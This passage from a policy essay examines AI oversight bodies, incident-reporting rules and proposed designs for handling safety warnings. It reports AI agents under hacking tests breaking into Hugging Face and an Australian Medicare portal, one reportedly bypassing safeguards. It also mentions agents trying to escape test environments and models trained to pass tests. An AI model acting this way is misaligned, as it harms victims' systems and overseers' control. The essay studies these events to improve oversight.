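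In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. Brooksley Born's agency lacked powerful allies, so having allies in the White House is of some benefit. But allies who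 can move a body's staff and stop its reports can also keep a warning from the public.

### The EU AI Office and the qualified alert

The European Union is the exception to the voluntary pattern. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents, test a model and inspect its source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The office is therefore better protected from the companies than AISI or the American centre, but it is not protected from the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry.

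A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office. The Commission chooses them, and they must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

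This gives outside scientists a formal route that Yukinobu Okamura lacked at NISA. However, the Act says only that the Commission "may" respond. The comply-or-explain power of Britain's Financial Policy Committee is stronger.

No alert from the panel seems to have become public by early December 2026, despite that summer's incidents. Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so this is only weak evidence that the panel has issued none. The panel may also lack information. It can ask the Commission to request documents from a company, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

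### METR and other private evaluators

Private organisations do some of the most detailed testing. METR, a research non-profit in California, is known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to models and computing credits. Taking no payment protects it from the most obvious kind of capture, but a company that disliked its conclusions could still decline to share the next model.

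METR also works under confidentiality agreements. To its credit, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. But readers cannot tell what a company would have refused to approve, and METR cannot appeal to a regulator if it disagrees with a company's decision.

### The breach of Hugging Face

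Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

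OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate, and all three published reports on 26 August. This was quick and open compared with the historical cases. Outside researchers published a detailed account of OpenAI's failure about six weeks after it happened, while TEPCO's tsunami calculation had stayed out of public view for years.

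But nearly every step depended on a company's choice. Hugging Face, the victim, chose to disclose the attack, and OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators and to pause. No government body is publicly known to have detected the breach or ordered any of the responses. OpenAI's openness is also a little less impressive because Hugging Face had already gone public, which made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent.

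### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, OpenAI was the first to know. One of its agents got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the target as a health statistics website and says the model had bypassed safeguards during training. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. The public heard about it later that month.

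Australia said that it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. That is reassuring about the harm, but unless Australian officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, the delay left them unaware for those weeks of a weakness that somebody else could have used. OpenAI may reasonably have wanted to establish the facts before alarming a government, but it could have sent a short provisional notice in the meantime with very little effort. It already knew from the July breach that its agents could get into other people's systems.

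Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that the incident concerned him, and the Cabinet Office promised to examine how to report near misses. In the United States, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the Treasury secretary among its members. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the force has 120 days for its work, including a review of how companies report breaches. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in late September, though press accounts disagree about which incident prompted this. The governments mostly promised to study reporting, so by December a company in OpenAI's position would still have had wide discretion over when to tell a foreign victim.

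### What companies must report

California has the best-known American rules. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

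The law defines an incident narrowly. It covers the theft or misuse of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or a loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Otherwise, a model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither of the 2026 breaches is known to have injured anyone. Either would probably have counted only under the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute whether that clause applied.

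European rules set a shorter deadline. The code of practice that the AI Office uses for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, though it is less clear how this applies to a model still in training. OpenAI's notice to Australia would have met a 15-day limit only if the company had learned of the access on or after 26 August, and would have missed a five-day limit if it had learned at any time in August. Both sets of rules require companies to report to the authorities but not to the victim, so even if a company reported on time, the owner of a breached website might not find out unless an official told them.

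California keeps companies' AI incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but outside researchers will not be able to check how officials interpret a particular incident.

The state also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to its attorney general or to federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protections might have helped the junior TEPCO staff who worried most about the tsunami. The special protection does not cover other employees, although an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

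An Illinois law adds audits. Auditors can look for problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose, whereas incident reports depend on the company recognising an incident.

At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Two weeks before the signing, ARI and other campaign groups had written to the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

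Congress may come closer to this after the Democrats' large gains in November. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be enough support in both parties to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers over a presidential veto. He campaigns for such laws and admits that the signs are not yet clear.

### The argument that fear of AI is a cascade

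If the public alarm about AI is an error, laws like these could do more harm than good. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that society was in a moral panic about AI. He divided the panic's promoters into sincere believers and companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, traced the funding of many of the organisations that warn of human extinction to a small number of wealthy donors. Both writers are describing what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs.

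Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades seems to fit. Hardly anyone can assess a frontier model personally, so most people rely on what others say, which is one of the theory's conditions for a cascade. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many readers will have given weight to the number of signatories, although the signatories had read each other's work and their opinions were far from independent. By late 2026, according to the polls Wiblin cites, 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly, so a politician now risks little by sounding worried.

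Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance. In their view, giving a precise percentage makes a guess seem more reliable than it is.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued in 2024 that precaution is warranted because nobody yet knows how to make an AI system more capable than people behave safely. Under the break-even rule, measures with small downsides, such as incident reports, are worth having even if the danger is improbable. The rule gives much less support to a long halt in development, which could delay useful medicines and other benefits. Whether a halt is justified depends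 heavily on the probability that Narayanan and Kapoor call unknowable.

Kuran and Sunstein recommended anonymous surveys to test whether people privately believe what they say in public. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. People answering anonymously have little reason to misstate their views to protect their reputations. However, only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and a survey cannot rule out an informational cascade, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it.

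Events since July also weaken the claim that the fear is entirely self-reinforcing. Hugging Face and the Australian government suffered real intrusions. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A cascade can still start from true events and exaggerate them, as happened with Alar, and a break-in at a statistics website is far less serious than human extinction. The best protection against exaggeration is a trusted source of facts. The White House has stopped most of the American centre's reports, which makes it harder for people to find out whether their fears are justified.

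### Forecasts and a laboratory trial

Past forecasts suggest that experts have underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys specialists and forecasters with good track records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, the experts gave AI about a 9 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the best general forecasters gave it about 2 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. AISI's staff made a similar mistake about their cyber exercise.

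A cascade of fear would normally lead people to expect too much of AI, so this counts against the claim that such a cascade has shaped experts' views. But it is evidence about how experts judge AI's abilities, and not directly about how they judge its dangers. Somebody could underestimate how soon AI will solve hard mathematics and still overestimate how likely it is to kill people.

The best experiment on whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work of making a virus found little effect. Researchers gave 153 people with little biology experience eight weeks to attempt tasks related to making a virus. They randomly assigned one group to use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other to use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against about 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many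 people had expected AI to help novices much more, based on written tests. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker in the summer of 2025.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined estimate suggested that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 per cent, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. With about 77 people in each group and so few finishing in either, the trial would have detected a doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time. Someone who already suspected a doubling should have lowered the odds of it by only about a quarter. The trial also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist, and companies have since released much more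 capable models.

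## Designing AI institutions that resist panic and still hear warnings

The virus experiment left important questions open, and an AI oversight body will often have to act on similarly incomplete evidence. It will make mistakes however it is organised, but past failures suggest ways to make them rarer or less harmful. Kuran and Sunstein's safeguards work mainly against false alarms, so an AI body also needs procedures that make officials deal with dangers they would rather leave alone.

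### Separating assessment from promotion and reassurance

A department that tries to attract AI investment should not employ the people who assess AI risks or control their budget, because it would then have a dual mandate like those of MAFF and Japan's industry ministry. Assessors should also not be involved in reassuring the public, because scientists who have publicly vouched for a product, as the advisory committee SEAC did for British beef, will find it harder to change their minds about it. Assessors should publish their findings, and ministers should explain under their own names how they plan to respond.

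Hallett recommended a similar separation for Northern Ireland. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers on Covid-19 while also running public health policy inside the health department. He told her it almost seemed as though he was "trying to wear two hats", but maintained that his professional advice was independent. Hallett found it hard to see how his advice could avoid reflecting the department's interests, and wanted the post's managerial duties removed.

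Assessors who are separated from ministers may not know what ministers need. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural subgroup, told Hallett that its advice often "appeared to disappear into a black hole". Hallett wants officials to tell advisers how governments have used their work, which they can do without influencing the next assessment. Separation has a mixed record. Britain's Food Standards Agency handled the rule on older cattle well, but Japan's new nuclear regulator still accepted misleading earthquake data.

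### Warnings that somebody must answer

NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, did not have to answer Yukinobu Okamura's objection about tsunamis. An AI institution could avoid this fault if it let anyone, including company staff, submit a warning and published a reasoned answer by a fixed date.

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* gives an independent safety board for nuclear weapons sites a right of this kind. The board publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must state in writing within 45 days, or up to 90 if the board allows it, whether he accepts them. If he refuses, the board must either repeat its advice or revise it, and he must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. When the board thinks a threat is imminent or severe, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who makes the decision and explains it to Congress.

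The energy secretary can refuse a recommendation, so policy stays with the government, but he has to give an answer. The ordinary procedure would be too slow for many AI warnings, so an AI body would need the urgent route more often. Since 2013 the board has had to show the secretary a draft 30 days before it sends a recommendation. If he accepts it, he has 90 days to write a plan and normally another year to carry it out.

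The safety board consists of specialists, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets any member of the public petition it to change, suspend or revoke a nuclear licence. The results are discouraging. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), the NRC issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. This does not prove that it ignored good warnings, because even if one petition in twenty deserved an order on average, a batch of 38 would include no such petition about 14 per cent of the time.

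The auditors did find faults in how the commission handled petitions. Staff could reject one if a "proceeding" was under way, but nobody had clearly defined the word. Staff first contacted one petitioner 26 days after the one-week limit, and one proposed decision came 56 days late. Some employees said they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Petitioners complained that the staff who reviewed a challenge had also made the original decision. The commission had promised to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no sign that it had. An AI body should give each warning to somebody who did not make the decision it challenges. It should also keep the grounds for rejection short and clear, and publish how many of its answers were late.

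Publicity puts some pressure on people to answer warnings. In England and Wales, a coroner who identifies a risk of future deaths must report it to whoever may be able to reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*). The chief coroner publishes most of these reports. Every six months, the judiciary also names recipients who have not replied, most recently in *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026).

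The Australian state of Victoria also requires organisations to respond to its coroners' recommendations. Researchers surveyed 153 organisations that had received them, and 90 replied. They said they had accepted and carried out 37 per cent of the recommendations and rejected 27 per cent. Some might have made the same changes without a legal duty to respond, and organisations that had ignored a coroner were probably less likely to fill in a survey. The evidence that the duty prevents harm is therefore weak. But the duty does create a dated record of who knew about a danger, which NISA never kept.

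### Publishing gaps, ranges and disagreements

An AI test that finds nothing can mislead people, as the early assurances about BSE did. Suppose evaluators run an agent 300 times and never see it try to leave its test environment. If it tries once in every 100 runs on average, they had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. If it tries once in every 10,000 runs, they had only a 3 per cent chance. At that lower rate, an agent that customers used a million times a day would still make about 100 attempts daily.

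When evaluators report that they did not find a behaviour, they should therefore also list what they did not test. They should state how rare a behaviour their test could have detected and which version of the model they used, since the public version may have different safeguards. A long list of gaps may go unread, so evaluators should include only those that could change a decision. Gaps that would help an attacker belong in a confidential annex.

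Hallett found a related weakness in SAGE's agreed minutes, which only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on SAGE's modelling subgroup, told her that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers their decisions down one route. Hallett still judged the consensus approach effective on balance. One participant estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who heard conflicting opinions would ask his advisers which one to believe and end up relying on one person.

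Hallett's compromise is to keep the agreed view but add the group's level of confidence, the main uncertainties and their causes, and a menu of options. An AI body should go a little further and let a dissenter add a short paragraph on what evidence would change her mind. A confidence rating shows that experts are unsure, but it doesn't explain why one of them disagrees. The paragraph could be anonymous, since publicity can discourage dissent, as it did at the Federal Reserve. Dissent left out of the minutes can still reach ministers. In September 2020 Boris Johnson held his own meeting with dissenting scientists. If dissenters publish their reasons, other experts can check them.

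Publishing ranges also has a drawback, because people quote the most dramatic number. In autumn 2020 the British government publicly cited draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. The scenarios showed what could happen without new measures, but ministers and others treated them as forecasts, and newspapers attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. An AI body should print the main assumption next to every alarming figure, even if some readers will ignore it.

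### Real and assigned dissent

Publishing dissent achieves little if everyone on the committee agrees. Organisations worried about this sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever she believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this technique with sincere disagreement in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

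In the first, volunteers considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. They sat in groups of four and communicated only by computer, so the experimenters could script the messages that each person saw. Everyone initially favoured a low award. Some volunteers then learned that all their companions agreed with them. Others saw one companion argue for a high award, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. The arguments were identical in both cases. When the volunteers wrote down their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced the sincere dissenter gave balanced attention to both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

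In Nemeth's second experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. A scripted accomplice played either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate who openly believed her arguments, openly disbelieved them, or kept her opinion to herself. The advocate who believed her arguments differed from the sincere dissenter only because the experimenter had asked her to play the part. But only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones.

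Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) did measure this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, by asking groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, they divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone, but the three could by pooling what they knew.

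| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7 per cent) |
| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26 per cent) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62 per cent) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up more of the information. One unanimous group discussed no information. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent was barely statistically significant, so it is less certain that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong. Having one member who was right helped much more, which supports the criticism that Southwood's working party on BSE should have included a specialist.

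Devil's advocates still have some value. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found the technique improves group decisions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that structured criticism led middle managers to better decisions than seeking consensus did, though they accepted those decisions less readily. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. The two can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups became less inclined to persist with a losing investment when their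 members really disagreed and one of them also acted as devil's advocate.

An AI body should therefore appoint people whose published work shows that they already disagree about the dangers, and ask one of them to criticise each major finding. A divided panel may quarrel, as Southwood feared, so it will need a firm chairman and a deadline. The experiments also leave out an important difficulty, because their volunteers lost nothing by disagreeing, whereas some IMF staff feared for their careers.

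### A second reviewer with separate access

Disagreement is also useful when a body decides which warnings to investigate. Suppose it receives 100 warnings, of which 5 are real. A reviewer recognises 60 per cent of the real ones and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others, so she catches 3 dangers and raises about 5 false alarms. Now suppose a second reviewer is equally good and makes her mistakes independently, and either reviewer can open an inquiry. They miss a real danger only when both overlook it, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so on average they catch 4.2 of the 5.

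| Arrangement | Real dangers caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can open an inquiry | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Two reviewers who always reach the same verdict | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same dangers but raise different false alarms | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must agree | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A single reviewer could also catch 4.2 dangers by accepting weaker evidence, but she would raise about 17 false alarms instead of 9. This estimate uses the standard statistical model of such judgements, in which the apparent strength of real and false warnings follows two bell curves of equal width. Adding a second reviewer works better because she contributes information as well as lowering the threshold. If both reviewers miss the same dangers, that gain disappears, and they may still double the number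 of false alarms. The last row suggests that one reviewer should be enough to open an inquiry, which costs little, but that a very expensive measure should need both to agree.

Two reviewers who read the same company summary will probably both miss whatever it leaves out, so each should have a legal right to test the model directly. AISI lacks that right. U.S. nuclear weapons law entitles the safety board to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information. The energy secretary may withhold information only from people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. If the secretary refuses a written request, he must do so in writing, and both he and the board report such refusals to Congress twice a year.

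Giving a second evaluator access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely, and repeating expensive tests uses staff and computing time. Nobody has yet shown how many more AI dangers a second evaluator would catch. The benefit depends on how different the two evaluators' mistakes are, which an institution could estimate by sometimes giving both a model with a known fault.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

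When TEPCO put off its tsunami defences, nobody had specified what finding would end the delay. A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that obliges a body to act or to explain publicly why it will not. Triggers can also prevent overreaction. A trigger that required a case outside Fort Dix would have prevented the 1976 swine flu vaccinations.

A trigger has little effect if officials can ignore it without explanation. It may also be set at the wrong number if it is chosen before anyone understands the danger. Officials should therefore have to act when a trigger is met or explain why they haven't, as with the recommendations of Britain's Financial Policy Committee, and the trigger should have a review date.

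Precautions that cause little disruption, like those that officials neglected in the four failures, should not wait for a trigger. An AI company can preserve an agent's records, switch off one of the agent's functions for a month, or tell a website's owner that an agent may have broken in. Withdrawing a product that hospitals depend on is much more disruptive and should usually wait for verification.

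For models that anyone can download, the release itself is hard to reverse because people will keep their copies, so a short delay is the cautious choice. But temporary measures often outlast their purpose, and the small burdens they impose add up when most warnings are false. Each precaution should therefore end on a set date unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Officials should also explain the reason for each precaution, which British ministers failed to do properly with the offal ban.

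### A hypothetical warning, from receipt to decision

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a national AI safety office can test any model, and companies must follow its recommendations or publicly reject them. On 1 March a hospital engineer tells the office that an AI agent that installs software updates left a hidden user account behind in 3 of 40 trial runs. An intruder who found such an account could reach patients' records. The next day the office publishes the date of the warning, its general subject and a promise to answer by 15 April. It keeps the technical details private so that attackers cannot use them.

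Two reviewers read the report by 4 March. The office's own engineer thinks the hospital set up the agent incorrectly. A university researcher with separate access finds the report credible, which is enough to open an inquiry. With the error rates above, the two reviewers would disagree on 2.4 of the 5 real warnings and 9 of the 95 false ones, so about 21 per cent of the warnings they disagree on would be real.

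The office then compares two precautions against a possible loss of £500 million. Stopping the agent from creating accounts until 15 April would cost customers £2 million and prevent half the loss, so it is worth doing if the chance of that loss is above 0.8 per cent. Suspending the agent would cost £150 million, because hospitals would have to install security updates by hand. It would prevent nine tenths of the loss, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 33 per cent. The office thinks the chance is unlikely to exceed 21 per cent. It recommends the temporary restriction, and the company agrees.

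Before testing begins, the office commits to recommending suspension, or publishing its reasons for not doing so, if a hidden account appears in any of 300 runs with the standard settings. None appears. The tests had a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run in 100, so the chance that such a fault exists under standard settings falls from at most 21 per cent to about 1 per cent.

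The university researcher also tests the agent with the unrestricted administrator rights the hospital had given it. Hidden accounts appear in 9 of 100 runs. The trigger does not cover these settings, but any customer who uses them is at risk.

On 12 April the office publishes its answer. It confirms the engineer's report and recommends that the company permanently block the agent from creating accounts when it has administrator rights. It does not recommend suspension, and the restriction on everyone else ends. The office also notes that nobody tested tasks longer than a day or several agents working together. Its own engineer attaches a dissent, arguing that customers should choose their own settings. The office will reopen the inquiry within two days if anyone finds a hidden account under standard settings.

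If the warning had been false, the office would have cost customers £2 million and used six weeks of its staff's time. If it had waited for proof before acting, some hospitals would have stayed exposed for those six weeks.

### What could go wrong

People could flood the office with warnings, especially now that AI systems can write plausible ones in bulk. If it received 1,000 warnings but still only 5 were real, the two reviewers would open about 97 false inquiries to catch 4.2 dangers on average. At 150 hours each, the inquiries would take about nine people a full year. A quick first check could remove duplicates and reports without evidence. Hallett agreed with Chris Whitty that a central clearing house for requests would have helped SAGE similarly. But if the first check discarded one real warning in five, the office would catch only 3.4 dangers on average. It should therefore re-examine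 a random sample of the warnings it rejects. This would also let it estimate how often it misses a real danger, which inquiries into famous failures cannot do.

A public channel will attract people with other motives. A company might report a rival's model, or a political party might use an inquiry to embarrass a minister. Submitters should declare their interests, but the office should still judge the evidence, since a warning can be exaggerated and partly right, as Richard Lacey's was about BSE. Ministers should decide how much to spend and whom to protect, because those choices depend on values. If the assessors publish a break-even probability for each precaution, a minister who rejects one because of its cost will find it harder to claim to have rejected it on scientific grounds. A legislature could still end an inquiry, as Congress ended Brooksley Born's, but a public register would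 show which warnings it had left unanswered.

Many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. The office would repeat the mistake of Southwood's working party if it excluded them all, and NISA's if it relied on them. It can question a company's engineers as witnesses and hire former employees, as long as nobody judges a company in which they still have a financial interest. Its two reviewers should not come from the same company, because people who learned the work in the same place are more likely to miss the same things. The office will also have to pay well, which the American testing centre can hardly afford to do.

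Companies have legitimate secrets, but they could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. The nuclear weapons law keeps classified details out of the safety board's published recommendations, but Congress still learns when the energy secretary has refused a written request for information. An AI office could also publish its decision and withhold the method of attack. A company should be able to correct errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets, but publication should not require its approval, as METR's report on GPT-5 required OpenAI's. An independent judge could settle disputes over what is secret.

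Triggers can also measure the wrong thing. In early 2020, Britain's narrow testing rules would have delayed any trigger based on confirmed local infections. An AI trigger may soon be out of date, as AISI's cyber exercise was. A company might train a model to pass a published test without making the model safer. The office should use several measurements, including real incidents, and keep some test questions secret. It should be free to act on a danger that no trigger covers, as the hypothetical office did when it found a fault that appeared only with administrator rights.
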